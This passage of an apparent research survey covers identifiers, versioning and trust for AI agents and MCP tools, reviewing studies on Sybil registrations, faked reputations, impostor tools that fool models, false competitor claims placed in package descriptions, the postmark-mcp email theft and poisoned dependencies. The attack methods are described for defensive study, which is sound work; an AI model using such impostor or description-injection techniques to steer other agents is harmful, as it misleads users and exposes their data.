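| `did:key` | New name | Same name | Nobody |
| `did:web` | Same name | Same name | The registrar or web host |
| `did:ethr` | Same name | Same name | Nobody, while the blockchain works normally |

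Only the last two survive both changes, and both need a shared record of the current keys. This again raises Saltzer's question of where the binding is kept. Here, it is kept on a website or a blockchain.

### Zooko's triangle

Few people could remember `1exq5yqbl6l48pf0fu7juhltjkrbu2rxf` or notice one wrong character in it. Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn, a software engineer, described the underlying trade-off in 2001, and it became known as Zooko's triangle. Ideally, people could read a name, it would need no central authority and nobody could forge it. Familiar kinds of name have only two of these properties:

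| Name | Readable | No central authority | Hard to forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| `agent.example.com` | Yes | No | Yes |
| `1exq5yqb...` | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Weather", chosen by the publisher | Yes | Yes | No |

Two people may want the same readable name, and somebody has to decide who gets it. Digests avoid this problem because nobody competes for a particular one.

Blockchain name services come closest to offering all three. The Ethereum Name Service gives a name such as `acme.eth` to the first person who pays for it, and the blockchain records the owner so that nobody else can use the name. But a stranger may have registered it before the company Acme did, so a user who trusts the name can still be fooled.

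A user's software can also keep a private contact list that links "Alice's weather tool" to the long name. This works well for agents the user has already checked, but it doesn't help when the user encounters a new agent.

Duda and colleagues combine the two kinds of name by publishing the key-derived name under the domain of the company that runs the agent, as in `1exq5yqb....openai.com`. They argue that people decide whom to trust from names like `travel.booking.com`, not from keys. This involves the registrar again, but with less power than before, because if the company lost its domain, clients that had recorded the key-derived name could still recognise the agent at a new address. However, Duda and colleagues suggest using the DNS name as the primary identifier, so many clients would probably record only that.

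### Agents that share a model

Publishers can also compute a digest of an agent's model, but this identifies only a group of agents. Ramil and colleagues make the point with a formal model. In any given setting, an identifier must have a value for every agent, and no two agents may have the same value. Any other attribute $a$ is only a "partial identifier" if some value $v$ belongs to more than one agent $x$:

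$$\exists v:\ |\{x : a(x) = v\}| > 1$$

In their example, AgentX and AgentY run the same release, so both have the model digest `0x9af4`. Neither this digest nor a version tag such as v2.1 can distinguish the two agents. In their model, only the DID identifies a single agent, and this assumes nobody has copied the agent together with its private key.

The DID doesn't show whether the agent still runs the model it registered, so Ramil and colleagues propose comparing the agent's behaviour with a baseline. In their example, a trading agent's response time has a mean of 200 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 15. The owner gets an alert when the response time differs from the mean by more than three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds, as it does when it reaches 280 milliseconds.

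The paper proves that such a check detects a swapped model if the swap changes at least one monitored measure by more than the allowed amount. A replacement that responded in 230 milliseconds would pass, and a slow network could cause a false alarm. The paper reports no experiments, so it isn't known how often either would happen.

### TessIndex

Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026), in *TessIndex*, use a random 96-bit number as the identifier, written like `tess:dxc5f73847t001q228d`. Among $n$ such numbers there are about $n^2/2$ pairs, and each pair has a 1 in $2^{96}$ chance of matching. For a billion agents, the chance of any match is therefore about

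$$p \approx \frac{n^2}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{2^{96}} = \frac{(10^9)^2}{2^{97}} \approx \frac{10^{18}}{1.6 \times 10^{29}} \approx 6 \times 10^{-12}$$

or 6 in a trillion. TessIndex also checks each new number against the existing ones and picks another if it finds a match.

The number stays the same when the agent changes. Each new version of the manifest, the file that describes the agent, gets its own digest. TessIndex stores the manifest on its own servers and the digest on a blockchain, so a client can detect any change to the manifest. The agent also has a longer, partly readable address, such as `a2a://portfolio-manager-agent.dxc5f73847t001q228d.token_swap.v0.0.1`. Because that address includes a capability and a version, it has the same drawback as the first ANS names.

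An agent listed in TessIndex still depends on a registry. TessIndex's servers issue the agent's number and hold an encrypted copy of the private key that signs updates. The creator unlocks that copy with a signature from a cryptocurrency wallet. TessIndex can also suspend an agent or delete it from active use, for example after confirming a report of malicious behaviour. Many users would welcome that power, but supporters of independent names object to it. A blockchain token shows who owns an agent's record, but the owner may still depend on a company for customers to find the agent.

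### ERC-8004

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for Ethereum and compatible blockchains, replaces the company with a contract, which is a program that runs on the blockchain. The contract registers anyone who pays the transaction fee. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, August 2025) linked each agent's number to a domain and a blockchain account, but left users to check that the domain belonged to the agent.

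A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, replaced this scheme with a transferable token. The full identifier consists of the blockchain, the contract's address and the next number in sequence, for example:

```
eip155:1:0x8004a432...   agent 22
```

This name belongs with the others because it needs no company's approval and the draft describes it as "censorship-resistant", although it comes from neither a key nor content. The owner can move the token to an account with a new key and can link it to a new description file after a software update, so the identifier can survive both changes.

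An owner can also sell the token. The reviews are attached to the agent's number, so the buyer presumably gets its good reputation too. The blockchain records the sale publicly, but a customer who doesn't check could mistake the new owner for the old one.

The description file can also change silently if it is on an ordinary website, because the owner can edit it without updating the blockchain. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 27% of the agents registered on the Base blockchain used such a file. Only 5% used IPFS, where any edit would have changed the file's name.

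### Half a million registrations

Xiong and colleagues collected every ERC-8004 registration on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to May 13:

| Blockchain | Registrations | No link to a description file | Valid file with at least one service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 53% | 3% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 9% | 4% |
| Base | 50,985 | 37% | 15% |

Most registered agents therefore offered nothing that a client could use. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created almost half of the registrations. Some bulk registration has an innocent explanation. A platform called Nookplot, for instance, appears to have registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate accounts. But many entries were copies of one another. The 50 most common descriptions accounted for 77% of agents with a usable description.

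The number has grown quickly since. According to a later revision of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), there were 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains by September 1, 2026. On the three that Xiong and colleagues studied, the total rose from 173,473 to 455,748 in less than four months. Some people registered many agents, each from a different wallet, possibly to collect free tokens that projects give to early users. Others registered many agents from one wallet. A limit on registrations per wallet would stop only the second group.

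A separate study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara also found many registrations but little activity, as *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) reports.

### Endless identities

These figures support the main objection to names that nobody has to approve. If Mallory's agent cheats a customer on Monday, Mallory can discard its key and return on Tuesday with a new name and no history. Mallory can also run a thousand agents that appear to be independent, which is known as a Sybil attack. A key proves that today's agent holds the same key as yesterday's, but it doesn't show who is accountable for the agent.

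Ramil and colleagues prove a theorem called "Sybil and Impersonation Resistance", but they explain that it covers only impersonation of an existing agent. They rely on blockchain fees to make mass creation of identities "prohibitively expensive". This is hard to reconcile with their assumption that attackers can register valid DIDs at negligible cost. The ERC-8004 registrations suggest that the assumption is closer to the truth.

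Reviews don't solve the problem either if the reviewers can be fake. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as apparently coordinated. When they removed those reviewers' feedback, 87% of the rated agents on Base had no valid reviews left. The median cost of faking or ruining a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains.

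One review can be enough, because the contract accepts almost any number as a score. If an agent has $n$ reviews with an average of $m$, an attacker can move the average to $\tau$ by submitting

$$v = (n+1)\tau - nm$$

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9. To bring its average down to zero, the attacker would submit a score of $-1{,}552 \times 99.9$, or about −155,000. The later draft limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required the agent's permission for each reviewer, but the deployed version has neither rule. The limit would have prevented this attack, though a malicious agent could still have approved fake reviewers for itself under the permission rule.

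The standard's designers warn against averaging everyone's reviews and expect other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust, but Xiong and colleagues found that such services didn't yet exist. The contract meant to record independent checks of agents' work wasn't in use on the three blockchains either.

The usual reply to the objection is to add credentials, which are signed statements about an agent from organisations that customers already know. In Duda and colleagues' design, the company that runs an agent can sign the agent's description, and so can a broker that has checked what the agent can do. Mallory could still create a thousand keys, but a customer could ignore any agent without a credential from an issuer it trusts. An issuer can withdraw its credential without taking away the agent's name, and the agent can look for another issuer. This helps less if most customers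 accept credentials from only one or two companies, because an agent that loses their support would keep its name but have few customers.

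## Does knowing the publisher make an agent safer?

*Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) argues that knowing who is making a request doesn't settle whether to allow it. This is an objection to supporters of publisher checks, who expect the checks to prevent harm. *Web Bot Auth* (Prosopo, 2026) makes the same objection to a scheme in which AI agents sign their requests to websites. A website can verify such an agent and still not want what it is doing. Prosopo sells bot protection, so it has an interest in the argument, but few supporters of identifiers would deny the point.

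The disagreement is about how much harm comes from mistaken identity. Checking publishers could stop most attackers if most of them pretend to be someone else, but it will prevent little harm if most of it comes through genuine components.

### Choosing between two tools that look the same

Anbiaee and colleagues measured how often an agent picks an impostor's tool when the real one is also available, an error they call provider misbinding. The agent could use two MCP servers. The legitimate server offered a tool called `data_fetch_and_store`, which fetches a dataset and stores it in a chosen place. An attacker ran the other server and could decide only what their own tool looked like. They couldn't tamper with the legitimate server, the network or the model.

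The researchers varied three features of the attacker's tool. Its name was either the same as the real tool's or unrelated. Its description was a copy of the original, an unrelated text, or a version of the original with added claims such as "officially verified". Its input schema either accepted the arguments that the task needed or didn't. Together, these variations gave 12 conditions. The researchers tested five models in each condition, using ten wordings of the same request and running each wording five times. This made 50 trials per model in each condition, and 3,000 in total.

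These are the shares of trials in which each model chose the impostor, for six of the conditions:

| Name | Description | Right arguments? | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen3.7 Max | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | Unrelated | No | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Copied | Copied | No | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Copied | Unrelated | Yes | 28% | 40% | 12% | 60% | 0% |
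| Copied | Copied | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% | 6% |
| Copied | Claims approval | Yes | 100% | 100% | 96% | 70% | 26% |
| Unrelated | Claims approval | Yes | 50% | 20% | 4% | 42% | 0% |

The models almost never chose an impostor tool that copied only the real tool's name. When the impostor also copied the description and accepted the right arguments, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 chose it every time. Claude Sonnet 5 chose it in 6% of trials and asked the user for clarification in the rest. Asking is safer, but the user then needs some way to tell the two tools apart.

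Half of the requests emphasised the trusted destination or the intended provider, and three models still failed on all of them. The models could see nothing that linked either tool to a provider, but guessing would still have picked the real tool half the time. Anbiaee and colleagues don't explain why the models did worse than chance. One possible cause is the order in which the client listed the tools. If so, the same models might have done much better with the order reversed.

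Even with an unrelated name, the impostor fooled four of the five models some of the time when it included a claim of official approval and accepted the right arguments. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most cautious model, but when the impostor had the real tool's name and accepted the right arguments, adding the claim of approval raised Claude's error rate from 6% to 26%.

These rates are a poor guide to how often agents choose impostors in ordinary use. The experiment had one task, and the researchers had already connected the attacker's server, which a real attacker would first have to persuade someone to install. Small changes to the setup also had large effects on the results. In one condition, when the attacker offered ten tools instead of one, Qwen3.7 Max's error rate rose from 40% to 100%, while DeepSeek V3's fell from 28% to zero.

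Anbiaee and colleagues conclude that clients need to bind each tool to a verified provider, but they didn't test this remedy. Their mathematical definition of a tool includes a verified provider, but the agent didn't receive one in any of the twelve conditions. The conclusion is still reasonable for a client that enforces the rule in software. If the user has asked for a particular provider and the client offers the model only that provider's tools, the model can't choose an impostor.

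Such a client might not need signatures for this. It already tracks which connection each tool came through, so it could label each tool with the name the user gave its server at installation. Verified identity matters more during installation, when the user has to decide whether a server presented as their bank's really comes from the bank.

### Showing the publisher to the model

A client could also show the model who published each tool and let the model decide how to use that information. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested this against publishers who use their own names and lie about a competitor.

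In their example, a coding agent has to choose between two software packages that do the same job, `connreef` and `poolwarden`. `connreef` has 69 times as many weekly downloads, and its latest release is 14 months newer. But the publisher of `poolwarden` writes in the package's description that development of `connreef` has stopped and that `poolwarden` is the maintained successor. The agent believes this and installs `poolwarden`. Nobody has impersonated anyone, and the registry has recorded both publishers correctly.

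The researchers tried several remedies on 72 such pairs:

| What the agent received | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The descriptions as written | 72 |
| Each description presented as a statement by its publisher | 72 |
| A valid signature attached | 69 |
| Attribution plus a warning that nobody checks claims about other packages | 51 |
| The false sentence marked as unverified and not to be used | 3 |
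| The false sentence removed | 0 |

Attribution made no difference because the model named the source of the claim but still relied on the claim. The signature barely helped. In half of the replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim, although a signature shows only who published the package. A badge for verified publishers could therefore make a dishonest publisher more persuasive.

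Models varied widely in how easily the false sentence misled them. When the agent had to call an installation tool, GPT-5.5 never chose the attacker's package, while Claude Opus 5 chose it in 60% of cases. Among the models that Louck and colleagues tested, larger or newer ones weren't consistently harder to mislead.

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found that information about sources had little effect. The researchers gave open-weight models 450 tasks and changed only whether a statement came from a trusted or an untrusted source. The agent's action changed in 5.4% of what they call competing cases and in 1.7% of supporting ones. The models may have ignored the source, or the statement may not have mattered much to the decision.

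Publisher identity was much more useful when a program acted on it. Louck and colleagues built a check that compares who wrote a description with whose product it describes. If a publisher makes a claim about somebody else's package, the program deletes that sentence before the agent chooses. The check stopped 130 of the 131 attacks that had succeeded without it and changed none of 348 ordinary choices. It requires the publisher's identity, but it doesn't have to establish whether the claim is true.

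The details of the rule matter. Louck and colleagues also tried trusting any package name that came from the package's own publisher, but this stopped none of the 131 attacks because the attacker was the publisher. The more successful rule still lets publishers lie about their own products.

### Certificates combined with other protections

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, came closer to testing certified identities as a remedy. They designed AttestMCP, an extension to MCP that requires each server to have a certificate. A commercial publisher gets one by proving that it controls a domain, and an open-source publisher gets one by linking a package registry account and verifying the maintainer's identity. Across 847 attack scenarios, AttestMCP cut the attackers' success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%.

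However, AttestMCP also authenticates every message, marks requests that come from a server and not from the user, and asks the user before data passes from one server to another. Maloyan and Namiot didn't test the certificates separately, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from identity.

Controlling the flow of data probably contributed a lot. For attacks that spread from one server to another, the researchers also reported results for different levels of isolation:

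| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MCP | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Ask the user before data passes between servers | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Block all such transfers | 8.7% | 61.8% |

With AttestMCP, 8.7% of these attacks succeeded, the same rate as with all transfers blocked. But by default, AttestMCP asks the user about transfers instead of blocking them. Either its other parts accounted for the rest of the improvement, or the tested version blocked transfers. Which explanation is right matters because blocking made agents fail about a third of the tasks they would otherwise have completed.

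The results also depend on users reading the permission prompts carefully, which most Android users didn't do. The models, such as GPT-4o, date from 2024. Nobody tried to bypass AttestMCP. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that AttestMCP doesn't stop a server with a valid certificate from serving malicious content. They attribute most of the remaining successful attacks to harmful instructions in material the agent had retrieved legitimately.

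### The postmark-mcp case

Postmark is a service that companies use to send emails such as receipts and password resets. In September 2025, the security firm Koi found that an npm package called `postmark-mcp` was stealing its users' emails. Koi called the package the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

The package's publisher had copied the code of Postmark's official MCP server from GitHub and put it on npm under the same name. According to Koi, the publisher was a software engineer in Paris who used a real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. The first 15 versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the publisher controlled. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the package's entry in a public vulnerability database, also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

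Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and estimated that some 300 organisations were leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. These estimates are guesses that assume a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use and each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi also sells software that detects such changes.

It is also unclear how much trust the package had earned. Koi's account suggests months of reliable service. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) reports that the publisher first uploaded the package on September 15 and released the harmful version on September 17. If those dates are right, the 15 good versions came out within about two days.

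A publisher check could have protected users who wanted Postmark's own server. Postmark said the package was an impersonation and that it hadn't published its MCP server on npm before the incident. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) notes that using the genuine server from GitHub would have avoided the attack. In the official MCP Registry, the impostor couldn't have used a name based on Postmark's domain without controlling that domain.

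But some users might have known that an independent developer maintained the package and accepted this, as people often do with open-source software. A publisher check wouldn't have helped them, because the harmful update came from the package's own publisher, who could have signed version 1.0.16 as validly as 1.0.15. Signed tool definitions, as in ETDI, might not have helped either. The extra line was in the code that sent the email, so the description that users had approved could have stayed the same.

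Publishing under a real name evidently didn't deter this publisher. The name was useful only after Koi had found the harmful line by other means. It gave Koi someone to contact and other projects to examine, and the domain that received the emails seemed to belong to one of those projects. The publisher didn't reply to Koi, and deleted the package from npm, which didn't protect people who had already installed it.

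*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, November 2026) showed that a tool with a valid signature can still leak confidential data.

### Harms that identity prevents, helps to trace or doesn't affect

A verified publisher makes an agent safer mainly against impostors and tampering:

| Harm | Effect of knowing the publisher |
|---|---|
| A stranger passes off a tool as a known company's | Can prevent it |
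| Someone alters a tool or its description after release | Can prevent it, if the publisher signed it |
| The genuine publisher releases a harmful update | Helps to trace it |
| A thief publishes with a stolen key or account | Helps to find the affected releases, but points to the wrong person |
| The publisher makes an honest mistake in the code | Helps users find someone to fix it |
| A genuine tool fetches a web page with hidden instructions | No effect |
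| The model misunderstands the user's request | No effect |

Even the preventable harms are avoided only if the client rejects components that fail the check and doesn't accept an unsigned copy when it expects a signed one. Preventing impersonation also requires someone to have decided which publisher they want. If a user asks for "a tool that sends email" rather than for Postmark's email server, an agent could choose a dishonest publisher's tool without mistaking who published it. A company can solve this with a list of approved publishers. Without such a list, users may have to rely on names, which can mislead, as on ClawHub.

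Tracing can prevent some harm indirectly. If investigators link a harmful tool to a publisher, they can examine that publisher's other tools and warn users. A publisher with a valuable reputation also risks losing it if a harmful tool is traced to it. This protection is weak when a publisher can easily discard its name and create another.

Identity is also useful for setting permissions, which is the best reply to Reyzelman. A company can't give one supplier's tool access to its calendar and refuse everyone else's unless its software can tell them apart. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes a design for MCP in which the client first verifies a signed statement of which servers it may use and how sensitive the data they handle may be. Because admitting a server doesn't mean trusting all its tools, the client then checks each tool against a separate list for that server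 and refuses any that isn't on it.

Permissions have limits too. The `postmark-mcp` server needed permission to send email to do its job. It added the hidden recipient after the agent had called it, so a list of permitted tools wouldn't have stopped the theft. Something outside the server would have had to check each email's recipients.

### A trial that would measure the benefit

None of these studies measured how much harm a verified publisher identity prevents by itself. Researchers could find out by giving the same agents the same tasks in six groups. The groups would combine three treatments of identity with two levels of isolation:

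| Treatment of identity | Ordinary data flow | Limited data flow |
|---|---|---|
| No publisher information | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Model sees the verified publisher | Group 3 | Group 4 |
| Client rejects any other publisher | Group 5 | Group 6 |

Comparing groups 1 and 5 would show the effect of enforcement alone, and comparing groups 2 and 6 would show what it adds to other protections. The attacks should include impostors, altered tools, harmful updates from genuine publishers and hidden instructions in retrieved data. Attackers should be able to register valid identities, as they can in reality. The researchers should also vary the order of the tools and use many different tasks.

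Tests of whether knowing the publisher makes an agent safer would have to count completed tasks as well as successful attacks, because no attack succeeds against a client that refuses everything. In Louck and colleagues' comparison, the strict version of one existing defence stopped all 131 attacks but also refused all 348 ordinary choices.

The overall benefit depends on which attacks people actually face. If attacks of type $k$ make up a share $f_k$ of all attempts, and enforcement reduces their success rate from $p_k$ to $q_k$, the total reduction is

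$$B = \sum_k f_k\,(p_k - q_k)$$

In the misbinding experiment, the impostor that copied the name and description and accepted the right arguments succeeded in 78% of trials on average across the five models. Suppose enforcement reduced this to zero and had no effect on other attacks. The overall success rate would fall by 7.8 percentage points if 10% of attacks used such impostors, and by 46.8 points if 60% did. Laboratory trials can measure $p_k$ and $q_k$, but estimating $f_k$ requires records of real attacks.

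The maker of a popular AI application could avoid estimating $f_k$ by running a trial among its own users. It would turn on enforcement for a random half of installations and count how many in each half ran a harmful component. Such incidents are probably rare, so the trial would have to be large. If one in 10,000 installations without enforcement ran a harmful component during the trial, and enforcement halved that rate, the company would need about 470,000 installations in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result might still overstate the long-term benefit, because attackers who now impersonate others could start publishing under their own names once most clients enforced the check.

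## What should a version guarantee?

Users of `postmark-mcp` who stayed on version 1.0.15 would have kept their emails private. To do that, they would have needed a client that refused 1.0.16 and some assurance that 1.0.15 hadn't changed since they installed it. How much assurance a version number gives depends on what the versioning scheme keeps fixed.

At the least, a version is a label that the publisher can use only once. A scheme can also keep the published metadata from changing, such as the description, package name and web address in a registry entry. It can keep the exact code from changing, including the third-party packages the tool needs to run. The most demanding guarantee would cover how a running service behaves, including the model that writes its answers.

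| Approach | Label | Published metadata | Code and dependencies | Running service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry checks | Yes | Yes | Names one package version, but not its dependencies | No |
| Signing by the publisher | Only if clients reject a second 1.4.0 | Yes, if signed | The signed file, plus any dependencies it contains or lists by digest | No |
| ANS | Yes | Only if the publisher supplies a description | No | No |
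| Ownership record in the DNS | No | No | No | No |
| Names computed from content | No label | Whatever the file contains | The named file, plus any dependencies it contains or lists by digest | No |

A name computed from a key fixes none of these, since the holder can sign anything with the same key.

### The census of the MCP Registry

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) analyzes a full download of the MCP Registry from August 2026, which contained 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, it compares each version with the next and counts changes to the description, packages and web addresses.

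Of these servers, 51.1% had changed at least one of the three. Kraishan calls a change silent if the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed, and 40.6% of the servers had made at least one such change. The most worrying kind was a move of the endpoint, the address where a remote service answers, to a different host under the same server name:

| What changed | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
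|---|---|---|
| Description | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Endpoint moved to a different host | 370 | 4.2% |

These figures are less alarming than they sound. For about nine in ten of the servers with a silent change, the description had changed, and a corrected typo appears to count as much as a new purpose. These descriptions are also the registry's own short blurbs, not the text that the model reads. Kraishan thinks most of the 370 servers that moved did so for routine reasons, but a company changing its hosting provider looks the same in the registry as an attacker who has taken over the company's account.

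The percentages also leave out the 12,743 servers with only one version. Across the whole registry, 21% of servers had changed something and 1.7% had moved an endpoint.

In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) followed the same registry for 89 days up to late July and found even less change. Only 11.9% of records and 3.3% of descriptions changed within 30 days. Among servers with enough observations, about three quarters never changed, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of the changes. A typical server is therefore unlikely to change in the first month after someone installs it.

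Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for weaknesses. Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding, most often a service open to the network without a login. This is only a correlation, and Kraishan attributes it to careless developers producing both. The scanner also raised many false alarms, and correcting for them reduced the share of servers with a high-severity weakness from 11.1% to about 7.6%. A history of silent changes may be a reason to look at a server more closely, but it isn't evidence that the changes did harm.

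In one respect the census probably understates the problem. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so Kraishan couldn't count changes to them.

### Fixed records and a moving "latest"

All of these changes happened in a registry that doesn't let publishers alter a published record. Suppose that Alice offers her weather tool as a remote service and publishes two versions:

```
version   address                         published
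1.4.0     https://weather.example.com     3 March
1.4.1     https://forecast.example.net    9 June
```

The record for 1.4.0 is the same in June as in March. But a client that asks for the latest version gets the first address in March and the second after June 9, so the user's requests now go to a different host. MCP doesn't notify clients that have already installed the server. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, clients don't alert users to changed tool definitions either.

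Model Context Protocol recommends the usual three-part version numbers and sorts them, when it can, to find the latest version. It marks any version whose string it can't parse as the latest. If Alice published a version called "spring" after 9.0.0, every client that follows the latest version would move to it.

A client that pins version 1.4.0 keeps the old address, which protects the user if a thief takes over Alice's registry account. But if Alice later gives up the old domain, a stranger could buy it and answer the pinned client's requests.

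Kraishan recommends that the registry store tool definitions, publish a machine-readable list of differences between versions, and require the user's consent for a move to a new host. The consent requirement seems to be a small burden on users. In the census, 441 of 37,160 version changes were moves to a new host, so a client that requested consent only for those moves would interrupt the user for roughly one update in 84.

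### Corelight's pinned servers

Pinning should work better for a server that runs on the user's own machine, because the client has the code and can compute its digest. But the digest of the server's package doesn't cover the packages it depends on. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reported in November on tests by Corelight, a network security company.

James Lagermann of Corelight examined a workstation in the company's lab. AI coding assistants on it started MCP servers through uvx, a program that downloads and runs Python packages. The configuration named an exact release or commit (a specific state of the source code) for every server, but one server still ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP software kit.

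The cause was the way that packages describe their dependencies. A package usually accepts a range of versions for each one. Its developers may also keep a lock file, which lists an exact version and digest for every package. For an invented dependency called `httpclient`, the difference might look like this:

```
declared by the server     httpclient  2.0 or later, below 3.0
installed on 1 October     httpclient  2.4.1
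installed on 12 October    httpclient  2.5.0
lock file                  httpclient  2.4.1  sha256:81c0...aa27
```

For one community server, uvx installed dependencies from their declared version ranges and ignored the lock file. Each time it rebuilt the server's environment, it took whatever versions were then available on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry for Python code, while the server's own version number stayed the same.

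Attackers can exploit this. In FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*, a developer describes how Cursor started one of the company's own MCP servers. The server hadn't pinned its dependency litellm, so uvx fetched a version that attackers had uploaded to PyPI minutes earlier. The developer noticed only because a bug made the malware start thousands of copies of itself, and the computer almost stopped responding. Pinning only the MCP server's version wouldn't have helped, because the malware was in a dependency.

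Corelight also reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry at every launch, or at every installation or image build. The 35 aren't a random sample, so the share across all MCP servers could be quite different.

Harmless updates can also change a tool's behavior without changing its server's version. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reinstalled several MCP servers at their recorded versions and found that three tools returned different responses. The servers' software kit accepted two major versions of a library that checks input, and the error messages had changed between them.

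To freeze a server, Corelight pinned its source to a commit and installed it once from a lock file with digests. It then launched the installed copy directly and turned off update checks. Over two weeks, five frozen servers started 457 times, and their package lists always matched the lists from installation day. This shows that the drift had stopped, although comparing package lists wouldn't reveal an edited file inside a package.

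A full lock would also have to cover the Python interpreter and the operating system's libraries. A container image can do this because it packages them with the server under a single digest. Docker now ties each local server in its MCP catalogue to one Git commit. This fixes the server's source, but two images built from the same commit could still contain different dependencies unless the build used a lock file.

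The client also has to check what it installs. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes a flaw that let four popular coding agents install plugin code that differed from the commit they had pinned.

### Remote services

FutureSearch responded to the attack by moving its MCP server to a remote machine, so that a harmful dependency could no longer reach users' files. The company could then check one copy of the server instead of relying on each user to check their own, but users could no longer check the code themselves.

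A verifier needs the code's bytes to compute its digest, but a remote service sends only answers. The operator could also send a digest of its code, but a dishonest operator could run new code and send the old digest. Pinning the answers doesn't work either, because some answers, such as weather forecasts, should change from day to day.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, contacted 1,000 randomly chosen remote servers from the registry in October 2026 and tried the same addresses again a month later. By then, only six had listed a different address in the registry. But in a group of 422 servers that they could compare across both dates, 99 reported a different version number. Operators evidently change what is behind an address much more often than they change the address. These 99 disclosed the change, but an operator who wanted to hide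 one could leave the version number unchanged.

An agent's behaviour can also change when its code doesn't. Its operator may edit the instructions or switch models, or an outside supplier may update the model under the same name. A version number for the agent would have to cover all of these changes to guarantee how the agent behaves.

A customer can test a service instead. Chen and colleagues propose recording a tool's answers to a set of test requests when the user approves it, then later sending a secret selection of those requests to see whether the answers still match. Over eleven weeks, they found changes in seven of 59 real tools whose version numbers had stayed the same. Three tools had changed their error messages, and another three were weather tools, whose answers are expected to change. The seventh recommended pages from Amazon's cloud documentation, and its answers drifted until,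 after 55 days, none matched the originals. None of the changes appeared malicious.

Chen and colleagues also replaced trusted tools with altered copies while an agent worked on 16 tasks. The check reduced the number of tasks in which the agent received a wrong value from 15 to nine. The remaining errors came from two tools, because none of the test requests exercised the parts that had changed. Each check could take up to 512 requests, which would be slow and possibly expensive for a paid service. The check also can't detect harm that leaves a tool's answer unchanged, such as the hidden copies of emails that `postmark-mcp` sent.

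### Attestation of running code

Some processors can produce evidence about the code they are running, a procedure known as remote attestation. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describe much the same steps:

1. The operator loads the program into a protected area of memory, which the machine's own operating system can't read or change.
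2. The processor computes a digest of what the operator loaded, called the measurement.
3. The customer sends a random number, and the processor signs it together with the measurement, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The random number prevents the operator from sending an old report.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects.

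*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that phones already use this hardware to protect keys and that cloud providers offer it to customers.

Attestation could help with the supplier who swaps the model behind an audited invoicing agent, a change that the ANS log can't reveal. If the auditors had recorded the measurement of version 1.0.0, the payment agent could refuse to deal with any agent whose measurement differed. The measurement can include the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, according to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026). But the supplier would have to run the model itself. If its program only forwarded questions to another company's model, the measurement would cover only the forwarding program.

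The measurement also covers only the code and data present at the start. It does not cover instructions the agent fetches later, unless the measured program checks them. Otsuka and colleagues describe a complementary method, SVIP, which aims to show that a particular model produced a particular output.

The customer also needs to know which measurement to expect. If it comes from the supplier, a match shows only that the supplier is running what it claims to run. To learn more, somebody has to read the source code, compile it and get the same bytes, which requires a build process that gives the same result every time. *They don't care about this* (2026) points out that this takes more time and skill than most users have. An auditor would probably publish the expected measurement instead, and customers would have to trust the auditor.

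A match doesn't show that the code is harmless. A server running version 1.0.16 of `postmark-mcp` could have produced a valid report that it was running that version. The customer must also trust the chip's manufacturer, and attackers have sometimes extracted secrets from protected memory by observing side effects such as timing.

Attestation therefore seems worthwhile for a few important services, such as an agent that approves payments. A free weather tool would gain little from it, and its publisher would have to arrange a new expected measurement after every update.

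### Late fixes and repeated approval

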